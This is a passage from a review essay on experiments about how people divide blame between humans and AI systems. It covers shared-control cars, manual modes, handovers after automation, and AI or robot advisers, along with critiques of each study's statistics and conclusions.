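|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2017 | 786 | Plain story | 59.6 | 76.5 | 16.9 |
| 2 | May 2017 | 382 | Plain story | 54.0 | 71.5 | 17.5 |
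| 3 | November 2016 | 389 | Choice between one death and five | 37.0 | 40.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | January 2019 | 375 | Mock news article | 61.0 | 71.7 | 10.7 |
| 5 | March 2019 | 2,000 | Mock news article | 66.6 | 69.2 | 2.6 |

The figure for Study 1 slightly understates the gap in shared-control cars, because the regression also includes cars with two humans or two machines. In shared-control cars alone, the human received about 20 points more than the machine.

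Study 3 differs from the other two because its drivers faced a dilemma. In the missed-intervention version, the car is heading for five men and neither driver steers it into one man instead. This isn't obviously an error. Awad and colleagues point to Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, whose report would forbid programming a car to trade one group of victims against another. Participants seem to have been unsure as well, since they gave everyone low ratings. In the bad-intervention version, steering into five men to spare one added only 12 points of blame, compared with about 60 for a clear error in the other two studies. If people were unsure that anyone did wrong, we would expect a narrow gap in blame between human and machine.

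The two versions of the paper also describe Study 3 differently. In 2018 Awad and colleagues reported no effect of driver type and warned that the main finding might not apply to dilemmas. The published version reports that Study 3 replicated the finding. The average gap was nearly the same in both, at 3.7 points in the earlier analysis, which included people who rated the programmer, and 3.6 in the later one, which left them out. But the earlier regression had an extra term that let the effect of role differ between humans and machines, so its main coefficient, 2.3 points, compared only primary drivers. The researchers also used a strict 1% significance threshold. The published regression averaged over both roles and showed a clear effect. Both analyses are defensible, but the effect is small enough that choosing between them changes the conclusion.

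The fall from about 17 points in 2017 to 10.7 in Study 4 has several possible causes, which the studies can't separate. The stories now looked like newspaper reports, participants no longer rated causation, and nearly two years had passed. The Tempe crash happened during that time, and coverage of it may have made people more willing to believe that a car's software can fail.

Studies 4 and 5 are easier to compare because they used the same articles and questions only two months apart. The main difference was that Study 4 recruited from Mechanical Turk, while Study 5 used a sample that the polling company YouGov had matched to the US population. The gap was 8 points smaller in Study 5, too large a drop to put down to chance. The Study 5 participants were older than the earlier Mechanical Turk samples (median age 49, compared with 33 in Study 1), and fewer had degrees (30%, compared with 55%).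 Any of these differences might matter, or the YouGov participants may have read less carefully and given both drivers similar numbers.

The human's average stayed between 69 and 77 in all four studies without a dilemma. The gap closed mainly because the machine's average rose, from the fifties in the first two studies to 61 in Study 4 and 67 in Study 5. (The 59.6 for Study 1 includes the all-machine car.) The members of the public in Study 5 blamed the human about as much as the online workers did, but they blamed the machine more.

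The gap of 2.6 points in Study 5 is statistically reliable in a sample of 2,000 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.9 to 4.3), and it went in the same direction in 33 of the 40 demographic groups the researchers examined. But it is about the same size as the effects of being human in the bad interventions of Studies 1 and 2 (2.1 and 3.4 points), which the researchers treated as no reliable difference. So there is little sign, in the only sample that resembles the US public, that two errors produce a leniency towards machines that one error does not. This comparison is across studies because Study 5 had no bad-intervention condition.

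The evidence suggests that when both drivers of a shared-control car err, Americans on average blame the machine somewhat less than the human, and perhaps only slightly less. Public summaries have made stronger claims. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a press release about the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, states in a subheading that people are more likely to blame human drivers than intelligent cars "for accidents", omitting the condition that both erred. It also mentions a total of almost 5,000 participants, which could give the impression that they all showed a sizeable effect.

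Liu and Du found the opposite in an experiment on partly automated cars, which the Society for Risk Analysis publicised in *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021). Participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human driver. But the scenario paired a malfunctioning system with an inattentive human, while Awad and colleagues gave both drivers the same kind of failure. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* contrasts Awad's shared-control cars with Franklin's sole drivers and similarly concludes that whether the human or the machine is blamed more depends on the comparison.

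### The argument for federal regulation

Based on their results, Awad and colleagues suggested that federal safety rules in the United States might have to replace standards set by juries. US courts partly set safety standards through tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, and juries often decide those cases. The researchers reasoned that if jurors are lenient towards the machine whenever the human has also erred, manufacturers will face too little pressure to improve it.

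Before the 1960s, American manufacturers largely escaped liability when a crash injured a car's occupants, because people blamed the driver. Federal law then introduced crashworthiness, which requires manufacturers to design cars that limit injuries in a crash, whoever caused it. Awad and colleagues cited this precedent and thought shared-control cars might need a similar correction. They also argued that clearer liability would help manufacturers, who raise prices when they can't predict what crashes will cost them.

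The researchers also saw one risk of the opposite kind, because a machine that wrongly overrides a careful human driver receives far more blame than the human. According to the 2018 version, this car is unusual because the machine is there to correct the human, who has not been given the job of correcting it. A few widely reported crashes of this type could turn people against the technology. Drivers might also learn to protect themselves, for example by leaving a wrong override uncorrected so that the machine is blamed.

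The experiments are not enough to support the argument for regulation. They show that people blame the machine less than the human, but not that people blame it too little, which depends on how much blame each deserves. The two drivers may have contributed equally to the outcome, but their duties and abilities might differ. Participants in Study 5 also rated the machine's blame at 67 out of 100, so it is hard to say that they excused it.

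The size of the gap also matters. If jurors divided fault in proportion to the average ratings, the human's share would be 57% in Study 2 and 51% in Study 5. A 57% share might noticeably reduce what a manufacturer pays, but a 51% share would hardly change it. Jurors also hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. Awad and colleagues acknowledge the first two safeguards but think biases would survive them. Actual verdicts can test that prediction more directly than vignettes can.

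Awad and colleagues cite public reactions to real crashes as evidence that their findings apply outside the laboratory. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry's trailer in May 2016 and its driver died, a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence for this, but the rumour does suggest that people were ready to blame the human. However, the researchers had used this crash and the one in Tempe to motivate their research, so the same two cases are weak confirmation of it. In Tempe, the operator really was watching a television show, so people's attention to that can be explained without bias.

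### When neither agent supervises the other

In every two-driver car in these studies, one driver can override the other. Meier and colleagues (2025) instead had a human and a machine act independently, in stories set in driving, medicine and the military. In their first two studies, breaking a norm raised blame equally for humans and machines. In the third, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was human. The researchers concluded that people hold a machine to the same moral standards as a human when they see it as an autonomous actor.

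Supervision could explain the leniency, which would reconcile the two sets of results. People may treat a machine under human supervision as a tool and hold the supervisor responsible for what it does, but blame the machine itself when nobody supervises it.

Awad's data count against the version of this idea in which human supervision excuses the machine. The machine received less blame when it monitored the human than when the human monitored it (53 points compared with 57 in Study 1, and 49 compared with 60 in Study 2). The gap between the blame given to the human and to the machine was also wider when the machine was the monitor. A weaker version might still be right, in which people assume that the human is in charge of any shared car, whatever the formal roles.

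Supervision alone also did not produce a gap in blame. The secondary driver could override the primary driver in bad interventions too, yet the human and the machine received nearly equal blame there. The missed interventions differ in that both drivers erred. This suggests a simpler way to reconcile the findings, since Meier's first two studies mainly compare agents that broke a norm with agents that did not, and the two teams agree on that comparison. A story in which a human and a machine work independently and both make the same mistake could separate the explanations. If participants still blamed the machine less, the number of errors would matter and supervision would not, whereas equal blame would point to supervision.

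Meier's and Awad's findings may conflict less than they appear to. Meier's three studies averaged about 210 participants each. If their ratings varied about as much as those in Awad's Study 5, the margin of error on a gap between human and machine would be around 5 points either way. Studies of that size should easily detect a gap of 17 points, so Meier's finding of no difference is hard to reconcile with Awad's Studies 1 and 2 unless the situations differ. But studies this small would usually miss a gap of 2.6 points, so the same finding is compatible with what Awad and colleagues found in their representative sample.

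The conflict over how one agent's blame affects the other's is harder to resolve. Meier and colleagues found that the effect was the same for humans and machines. In Awad's first two studies, a machine monitoring a human received about 30 points less blame for a missed intervention than for a bad one, while a human monitoring a machine received only about 13 points less. People may expect a human to catch a machine's mistakes but not expect a machine to catch a human's, which could explain the difference. That explanation is speculative, and it doesn't fit well with a machine whose only job is to correct the driver.

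It is also unclear how strongly participants saw Hank as a supervisor. Awad and colleagues define the secondary driver's job as monitoring the primary driver, but when the machine is driving, the crash story calls Hank a passenger and says only that he has the option to override. Participants still gave him 70 to 73 points for not using it. Those ratings may measure blame for neglecting a duty to watch the road, or blame that comes merely from being able to take control.

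## Is a person blamed for not taking over from the machine?

Participants in the experiments by Awad and colleagues may have blamed Hank, the passenger in a car that was driving itself, just because he could have taken control. Other researchers have since added or removed the option to intervene, or made it harder to use. They found that people blame a person more if he had the option, and that they reduce the blame only a little if it would have been hard to use in time.

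### Adding a manual mode

The most direct test is *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024). A manual mode lets a person take control of an otherwise autonomous system. The researchers first asked whether people want one. According to *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 97 Americans considered two cars that could drive themselves without supervision and were identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10% more. Participants read that autonomous cars had a better driving record than human-driven ones, arrived sooner and had less wear. Most still wanted the manual mode. Arnestad and colleagues call this a thirst for "illusory control", though a buyer might reasonably pay for a way to move the car when its software fails.

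Next, 136 Norwegians read about someone who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than human drivers, but it swerves into traffic and hits another car, badly injuring both drivers. Half the participants read that the car could only drive itself, and the other half that it had a manual mode but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. On seven-point scales, participants rated the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, and how angry they felt. They also rated how liable the owner and the manufacturer were for the victims' losses.

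Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They held the manufacturer more liable than the owner, but less so when there was a manual mode. The pattern was the same among people who owned cars with some self-driving features, such as Teslas.

In the manual-mode version, the owner not only has the option to drive but also decides to let the car drive. The owner in the other version makes no such decision on the day of the crash. The extra blame may therefore be for that decision, not for failing to grab the wheel when the car swerved. The distinction matters because the owner had plenty of time to choose a mode but probably almost none to react to the swerve.

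The researchers ran three more Norwegian studies, set in medicine and finance, and participants again blamed the human more if the system had a manual mode. In one, a robot surgeon removing a cancerous prostate mistakes a healthy artery for a tumour, and the patient dies. In another, an AI radiologist takes an early tumour for healthy tissue, and the patient eventually dies. In the third, a financial planner leaves a widow's account to a stock-picking robot, which puts all her money into a company that declares bankruptcy hours later. In all three, participants held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the human, but the manual mode again narrowed the difference.

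These studies show that the effect is not limited to cars. They give weaker support to the researchers' further claim that people assign more responsibility even to humans who lack the time or ability to take control. A surgeon might have a second or two to stop the robot, but a planner could have looked at the widow's account before the robot traded, and a radiologist could have read the scan. People who blame the planner or radiologist for not checking the machine's work are blaming them for failing to do something they could have done.

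### Why the option adds to the blame

Arnestad and colleagues' last study tested two explanations. They told 454 Americans about a fully autonomous car that injures a child by mistake. In different versions of the story, the car did or did not have a manual mode, and its AI was either as likely as a human to make mistakes or less likely. Participants rated how far the person in the car had caused the accident (perceived causation) and how far that person could have changed the outcome by acting differently (counterfactual judgement). A manual mode raised both ratings, and participants who gave higher ratings on either tended to blame the person more.

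The researchers varied the manual mode but only measured the two beliefs, so the study can't establish that the beliefs produced the blame. Someone who already disapproves of the owner may then see the owner as more of a cause, as Alicke's culpable control model predicts. The two explanations are also hard to separate because people often judge whether an action caused something by imagining what would have happened without it.

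Participants held the human liable even after reading that the AI was safer than a person. Arnestad and colleagues suggest that people accept the statistics but think a human could have done better at that particular moment. That belief may well be correct but still a poor reason for blame. Suppose a human would crash on one trip in 1,000 and the car on one in 2,000, and that the two make unrelated mistakes. If the car has just crashed, there is a 99.9% chance that a human would have completed the same trip safely. But the owner had no way to know that the car would fail on that trip, and driving every trip would have doubled the number of crashes.

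Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" captures the difference because it averages an agent's responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible beforehand. Letting the car drive has a degree of blame of about 1/2,000, compared with about 1/1,000 for driving, so by that measure the owner made the better choice. Participants who focus on the one trip that went wrong will tend to judge it the worse choice.

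### Drivers who had stopped paying attention

The owners in Arnestad's stories had bought cars that needed no supervision. When Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ran their experiment for *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), most automated cars on sale were only partially automated, and their makers required the driver to stay alert. The researchers wanted to know whether people make allowance for the fact that supervising a machine dulls attention.

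Researchers gave 250 people with driving licences one of five stories each. In every story, the car has driven itself successfully for a long time when it meets an unfamiliar situation and asks the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so and the car crashes. In one story, Robyn has been watching the road throughout. In two, Robyn has chosen to do something else, either looking for a podcast for a few seconds or reading news articles for a few minutes. In the other two, Robyn's mind has wandered, briefly to dinner or more deeply to holiday plans.

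Participants rated how aware of the situation Robyn was and whether Robyn could take control successfully. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were, all on 100-point scales. The question about responsibility was deliberately broad and covered legal, causal and moral senses, so the answers are not pure ratings of blame. A rough calculation from the published regression gives these averages:

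| Rating of the driver | Attentive | Distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | 81 | 34 |
| Ability to take control | 75 | 41 |
| Responsibility for the crash | 73 | 86 |

Participants clearly understood that a distracted driver would find it harder to take over, but they held that driver more responsible than one who was not distracted. The size of the increase is very uncertain, ranging from almost nothing to about 30 points. They held the car and the manufacturer far less responsible than the driver, by about 65 and 56 points respectively in the regression. They did not hold either more responsible when the driver was less able to act.

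A distracted driver is less able to take over, but is also failing to supervise. People might blame the driver less for the first reason and more for the second, so the extra blame could hide the reduction. Beckers and colleagues tried to separate the two effects statistically, and found that participants who thought Robyn less able did not reliably hold Robyn less responsible. Reduced ability could still have had a modest effect. At the upper limit of the margin of error, the fall in perceived ability from 75 to 41 would have lowered Robyn's responsibility by about 8 points.

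Participants held daydreaming drivers about as responsible as drivers who had chosen to look at a screen, even though nobody decides to let their mind wander. They gave similar reasons in both cases, so they may not have thought much about the difference. In the published wording, the driver thinking about holiday plans was inattentive for "a few seconds", although the researchers meant this to be one of the long distractions.

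The paper's full title says that drivers are blamed for crashes they "cannot reasonably avoid". The researchers judged the crashes unavoidable based on studies of how people supervise machines. Participants rated a distracted driver's ability at about 41 out of 100, far from impossible, so they may have thought that Robyn still had a fair chance.

Beckers and colleagues compare the ratings with a proposed norm that a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability to control the car, and they call the excess a "culpability gap". The norm is plausible, but the size of the gap means little because 41 points of ability are not equivalent to 41 points of responsibility. The finding that responsibility did not fall when ability did is more informative.

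Many participants also wrote, when explaining their ratings, that the driver should have been supervising, had chosen to buy or use the car, or should have known from the manual what the car required. Only a few mentioned human limits such as slow reactions, and they gave the driver less responsibility than others did. About four in five participants had never or rarely driven a partially automated car, so most had little or no experience of how hard it is to keep watching one.

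The driver's duty to supervise may also explain why these participants put most of the responsibility on the driver, while Arnestad's put most of the liability on the manufacturer. Robyn had to supervise the car, which had signalled that it needed help, whereas the owner in Arnestad's study had a car that was supposed to need no help. The two teams also asked different questions. Arnestad's asked about liability for the victims' losses, which brings to mind who can afford to pay and so favours naming a company.

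### Crashes after a handover

Robyn's crash follows a handover, in which a machine passes control to a person. *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (Avery, 2022) describes several small experiments on handovers, all with Americans eligible for jury service. In the first, 30 people each read sixteen reports of crashes in which a car's AI had told the human to take over. The reports differed in how often the human got to drive, how difficult the conditions were, and how long after the handover the crash occurred. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning both equally.

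The average was 12.5, and none of the sixteen crashes averaged as high as 28. Some of these verdicts are unsurprising, because the human had been driving for half an hour or more before the crash. But participants also put most of the fault on the human when the handover came only moments before. Two more groups of 30 used a scale with the AI's developers, or the company that created it, in place of the AI, and gave similar averages of 12.5 and 15.4.

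A single scale works like a divided rating, so the scores show that participants found the human much more at fault than the AI, but not whether they thought the AI's fault was small. Avery also asked 35 people about a range of terms, including fault, blame, factual cause and legal liability, and found no reliable differences between them. This is weak evidence that people treat the terms as equivalent, because each person read about one crash and answered all the questions together, which encourages consistent answers. Carro and Lagnado also found that judgments of cause and blame differed in the case of the hacked bank accounts.

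Avery compared a machine with a human in the same role to find out whether people blame anyone who receives a handover, or only someone who receives it from a machine. The comparison used a story about bail rather than driving. A 26-year-old Black man is charged with assault and battery. An expert recommends bail of $40,000, although $5,000 would be more usual, and the judge agrees. The man can't pay and spends a long time in jail before the charges are dropped. Auditors later conclude that racial bias may have affected the decision. The expert was an AI for half of the 130 participants and a person for the other half. Both groups read that the judge had the final say but rarely departed from the recommendations.

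On a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the expert), the average was 37.6 when the expert was an AI and 46.8 when it was a person. Participants therefore put more of the fault on a judge who relied on an AI than on one who relied on a person. If the type of expert made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Avery concludes that people divide fault equally when one human hands over to another. The average for a human expert is close to 50, but its margin of error runs from 41 to 52, so participants may have leaned slightly towards blaming the judge.

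A judge who can take time over a recommendation is also in a very different position from a driver who suddenly has the wheel. The judge makes the decision with an adviser, and the 37.6 is much closer to an even split than the 12.5 in the driving study. Without a story in which one person hands the wheel to another, the driving result could reflect the ordinary view that whoever is steering is responsible.

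Avery's explanation is that people look for an agent capable of acting morally and find only the human. Participants rated the AI's moral capacity at 18 out of 100, compared with 50 for the human expert and 63 for the judge. Participants also assigned more fault to agents with higher ratings, but the relationship was weak. The published statistics imply that moral capacity accounts for about 2% of the variation in fault.

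A last experiment, with 80 people, repeated the bail story with the AI. Half the participants first read about research showing that handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage. Their average was 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others, so the extra fault on the judge disappeared. This suggests that people blame the recipient partly because they overestimate how well anyone could perform in that position. But the added text said plainly that handovers set people up to fail, so some participants may have guessed which answer Avery expected. Answers also varied more among those who read the text. Avery suggests that a few of them may have judged more harshly, perhaps because they thought a judge who knows the risk should take more care.

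### Responsibility without any controls

People may blame someone in an automated car for an injury even if that person could not have taken over. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments, with 2,668 participants, that compared the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three could control the vehicle, and each vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way. Participants held the owner and the driverless-taxi passenger more responsible than the passenger in the ordinary taxi.

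The result held in China and South Korea. It also held whether participants imagined themselves as the occupant or judged someone else, and even when the occupant was not in the car at the time. Zhai and colleagues found that participants expected the occupants of driverless cars to have foreseen what might happen, and that this expectation accounted for the extra responsibility. Participants did not think these occupants had more control.

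This fits the idea that people blame the earlier decision to rely on a machine. Another possible reason is that a driverless taxi, unlike an ordinary one, has no driver to hold responsible, so participants who wanted to blame a person may have blamed the only one in the story. People may also expect less foresight from passengers once driverless taxis are familiar, because taking one may then seem no riskier than taking any other taxi.

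The finding is compatible with those of McManus and colleagues, whose participants blamed someone who merely used an automated vehicle less than someone who drove the car themselves. The two papers suggest that people blame the occupant of a driverless car less than a driver but more than an ordinary passenger, and that they blame the occupant more when the car has a manual mode.

### Does a person need a real choice?

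Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, put participants in the supervisor's position and asked how responsible they felt, whereas participants in the studies above judged someone in a story. The 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, six actions appeared on the screen, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

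Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with more. Having two, four or six actions made no reliable difference. Participants with one action could still refuse it, but refusing could not save the drone, and they almost never did. They seem to have distinguished this formal choice from one that could affect the outcome.

Observers in the other studies gave that distinction much less weight. The contrast is suggestive, but people have a motive to play down their own responsibility, and Faas and colleagues did not ask anyone else to judge the same crashes. An observer might have held the person who pressed the only available button just as responsible as the others.

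### Choosing to rely on the machine

One argument for blaming the person is that they could have avoided the situation earlier. Arnestad and colleagues link their results to a legal principle, *actio libera in causa* ("an action free in its cause"). Under this principle, people are accountable for an offence if they willingly put themselves in the position that led to it. As Dinerstein explains, a drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of a crash, but is still accountable for having chosen to drive drunk.

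Zhai's results and the written comments in Beckers's study both suggest that ordinary people reason this way. They bring up the decision to use the car, and they expect the user to have anticipated a failure. The Tempe crash shows why the argument can be persuasive. The car's alert came too late for anyone to act on, but an operator who had not been looking at a phone would probably have had an earlier chance to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

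The defence is weaker when relying on the machine was sensible. A drunk driver has chosen the more dangerous way of getting home, whereas Arnestad's owner chose the safer one. Dinerstein also notes that courts have held people liable both for using an aeroplane's autopilot and for failing to use it. If people will condemn either choice once it has turned out badly, having a choice can't be enough to justify the blame.

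The opposing argument is that it is unfair to blame people who had no reasonable chance to act. In research reviewed by Avery, some studies found that distracted drivers take more than five seconds to regain proper control after a handover, and others found times of between eight and forty seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 140 metres in five seconds and more than a kilometre in forty. But one of the studies Avery cites found that most drivers who had five or eight seconds handled the hazard safely, though a driver with only one second would have much less chance of doing so.

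Supervising is also hard because people pay less attention to a machine the more reliable it is. Avery cites a research review which found that experts and beginners both become complacent in this way, and that neither training nor explicit instructions prevented it. If so, most people will sometimes fail in a duty to stay alert for hours, however conscientious they are. The daydreaming driver is therefore a better test of the objection than the driver reading the news, and Beckers's participants did not treat the two differently.

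None of these experiments settles whether people would blame a person who had no chance to intervene. A direct test would tell participants that nobody could have reacted in time, check that they believed it, and vary whether the car had a manual mode. In the existing studies, participants may have thought that the person could have done something, or may have been blaming them for an earlier choice. Avery's information experiment suggests that beliefs about what the person could have done matter, at least in the bail story, because participants became more lenient when they learned how hard the task was.

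### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave the objection its best-known form. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a highly automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, which protects the technology instead of the person.

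One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. A faulty device caused the autopilot to disconnect, the pilots made a series of errors, and the plane stalled. Air France had already known about the fault and was replacing the device on other aircraft. Elish observes that the public and the official report focused on the pilots and treated the mechanical fault as an afterthought.

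A few prominent accidents can't show how often this happens, and the pilots of Flight 447 did make serious mistakes. But Avery's experiments show that people with no stake in a technology also put most of the fault on the human, so the pattern doesn't depend on a company's public relations. Judging whether the human's share is excessive requires a comparison. Awad's comparison with cars that had two human drivers suggested no excess. Avery's participants found a judge more at fault after bad advice from an AI than after the same advice from a person, which suggests a modest excess.

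Arnestad's manual-mode studies come closest to testing whether blaming the human protects the technology. The machine made the same mistake in both versions of each story, but participants held the manufacturer or hospital less liable when a person had the option of taking over, though still more liable than the human. In principle, a manufacturer could reduce its liability by adding a manual mode that hardly anyone could use in time. Most people in Arnestad's first study would have wanted a manual mode even at a higher price.

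## How much blame does an AI adviser take when a person makes the decision?

Many AI systems can only warn a person or recommend something, and the person decides what to do. Such a system is an adviser, and the person is the decision-maker. Outside medicine, experiments generally find that participants hold the decision-maker more responsible for a bad outcome, but also assign a substantial share of the responsibility to the adviser. It is less clear whether having an adviser reduces the decision-maker's blame.

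One reason to expect people to blame the adviser less than the decision-maker is that bad advice does harm only if the decision-maker follows it. The decision-maker could have chosen otherwise, so their degree of responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure is 1. The adviser's degree is also 1 if the decision-maker would have chosen correctly without the advice, but lower if they would have made the same mistake anyway. Readers of a story usually can't tell which is true. If they allow for both possibilities, they will hold the adviser less responsible, even when the adviser is human.

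### A driver with an AI assistant

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) tested one of the simplest kinds of adviser, a warning system in a car. In the story, a driver comes to a junction in poor visibility while another car, which has priority, approaches from the right. The driver's car has an AI assistant that is either inactive or active, and when active it helps the driver by speaking or vibrating the steering wheel. The driver then either crashes or avoids the crash. Each of 746 people recruited through Mechanical Turk read one version.

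Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver was responsible, and separately that the assistant was, on a scale from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). This scale is twice as long as the 0 to 100 scale used in most of the driving studies, so a change of 28 points here corresponds to 14 points there. The table shows how the average ratings changed when the assistant was active instead of inactive.

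| Outcome | Driver | Assistant | Difference with the assistant active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | −28 | +47 | Driver 68 points higher |
| No crash | −43 | +137 | Assistant 14 points higher |

The assistant gained more responsibility than the driver lost. Ratings of blame, praise and causation followed the same pattern. A speaking assistant received no more responsibility than a vibrating steering wheel, so a humanlike voice can't explain the result.

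Even with the 47-point rise, participants disagreed, on average, that the active assistant was responsible for a crash. They disagreed less strongly than they did about the inactive assistant, whose rating was close to the bottom of the scale. Since no average can lie outside the scale, the published differences imply that the active assistant's average after a crash was between about −50 and −15. When the driver avoided the crash, the assistant's average was between about 35 and 70, so participants agreed that it was responsible for the good outcome. The driver's average was above zero in both cases.

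### Why the assistant received more credit than blame

When the assistant was active, its rating was 86 points higher if the driver avoided the crash than if the driver crashed. The driver's rating differed by only 3 points. Longin and colleagues found this surprising, because earlier research had suggested that people assign more blame than praise.

One possible explanation is that people apply a stricter test of who counts as a moral agent when someone has been harmed, and a machine that seems to lack intentions may fail that test. Another is an "other-serving bias" found in research on human advice, in which people think an adviser had more control over a good outcome than over a bad one.

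The difference might also be reasonable. A warning probably helps prevent a crash if the driver stops in time, but it doesn't cause the crash if the driver fails to stop, so at worst the assistant didn't help enough. A story in which the driver crashes by following the assistant's wrong advice would better test whether people are reluctant to blame an AI adviser. The researchers also ran the crash and no-crash versions as separate stages with different participants, so some of the 86 points could reflect differences between the two samples.

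People may judge an AI adviser more harshly when they are assessing their own work. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who used ChatGPT tended to claim credit for correct answers and hold the AI responsible for errors.

### Sharing responsibility with a tool

Participants in all versions of Longin's story described the assistant more as a tool than as an agent. People don't usually hold tools responsible, so the researchers ran a follow-up study with 194 people to test whether any warning device would have the same effect. They used the same crash story but replaced the assistant with a device that did not use AI. The device's responsibility rating was 14 points lower when it was active than when it was inactive. The active device was rated 110 points below the driver, compared with 68 points below for the active AI assistant.

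Longin and colleagues concluded that people share responsibility with a machine as soon as AI is involved. They suggest that people attribute some kind of intention even to an AI system without a body, and so see it as having some control over what happens.

The evidence that the AI label raises the machine's responsibility is fairly strong, although the comparison is between two separately recruited samples. The evidence that only an AI device reduces the driver's responsibility is weaker, because the driver's rating was also 17 points lower when the ordinary device was active. That drop was not reliable in the researchers' statistical model, but the margin of error they report for the average drop, about 6 to 29 points, excludes zero and overlaps with the margin for the 28-point drop in the AI version. People may excuse a driver slightly for relying on any warning device.

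People can call something a tool and also hold it responsible without contradicting themselves. They say that worn brakes were responsible for a crash without thinking that the brakes did anything wrong. They may also expect a device with AI to recognise danger that a simpler one would miss, and so think that it could have done more. Dawtry and Callan's participants similarly blamed a factory machine more when it was described as an autonomous robot.

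In Mara and colleagues' study of the mushroom app, participants also blamed the AI while tending to doubt that it had a mind. In the second experiment, they gave the AI an average of 4.6 for blame on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave it an average of only 2.0 for having a mind of its own, on a scale from 1 to 5, and that rating was unrelated to how much they blamed it. Participants who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more, with a correlation of 0.63. Some of them may have blamed the app as a stand-in for the people who made it.

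### Advice about right and wrong

Unlike a warning, which gives the decision-maker information, moral advice endorses a particular choice. People might also expect a robot adviser to follow different norms from the person it advises. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) explores this possibility.

Hanson, Starr and colleagues (2024) reported two experiments on this kind of advice in *The Power of Advice*. In the first, 555 people judged a human or robot adviser, and blamed the adviser about as much as if the adviser had made the decision. In the second, with 1,326 people, the decision-maker could also be a human or a robot. The first result held up, and participants put extra blame on decision-makers who ignored moral advice, especially when a robot ignored a human's recommendation.

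These advisers received much more of the blame than the assistant in Longin's crash did. One likely reason is that they had recommended the choice participants were judging, while the assistant only helped the driver notice another car. Participants can give both the adviser and the person who decided high blame ratings, so blaming the adviser like a decision-maker doesn't mean excusing that person. People may still blame human and robot advisers differently. Hanson and colleagues' finding implies that if people would blame a robot more than a human for making a choice, they would also blame it more for recommending that choice.

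### Punishing people who follow selfish advice

In most of these experiments, the decision-maker is fictional and no money depends on the blame. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) used real choices and real money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Before choosing, some read advice to be selfish, some read advice to be generous, and others read none. Human volunteers wrote some of the advice, and the language model GPT-4 wrote the rest.

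A representative sample of 633 Americans then evaluated the decision-makers. These evaluators knew what the advice recommended, whether a human or an AI wrote it, and what the decision-maker chose. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point took three from the decision-maker. They also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (decision-maker fully responsible) to 100 (adviser fully responsible).

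When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average responsibility rating was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI, both well below the 50 that would have meant equal responsibility. The ratings may have been low because the decision-makers already knew exactly what each option paid, so the adviser gave them encouragement but no facts they needed. When the decision-maker had ignored generous advice and chosen selfishly, the average fell to about 16, with no reliable difference between human and AI advisers.

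The two-point gap for selfish advice is only just statistically reliable, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. They also told evaluators that the AI predicts the next word in a sentence, much as a smartphone does, which may have made the AI seem less like an agent than the assistants people now use.

Punishment depended on the content of the advice but not on whether a human or an AI wrote it. Evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice, 4.3 points if the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, and 6.1 points if the decision-maker had ignored generous advice. Selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth. The average was 4.35 points when the selfish advice came from a human and 4.33 when it came from an AI.

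Leib and colleagues see a discrepancy because evaluators held people who followed AI advice more responsible but did not punish them more. They suggest that evaluators may not have wanted to pay for extra punishment, or may have thought less about the adviser when they could punish only the decision-maker. The responsibility gap may also have been too small to show up in the punishments. The decision-maker's share of responsibility was about 62 with a human adviser and 64 with an AI, roughly 3% higher. If punishment rose in the same proportion, evaluators would have spent about 0.14 points more after AI advice. The experiment could not have detected that difference, because its margin of error was about 0.3 points either way.

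The punishments also support Hanson's finding that people penalise those who ignore advice. Evaluators spent slightly more on punishing generous decision-makers who had rejected selfish advice (2.2 points) than generous ones who had received no advice (1.9 points), although the extra punishment seems undeserved.

### Can an official hide behind an algorithm?

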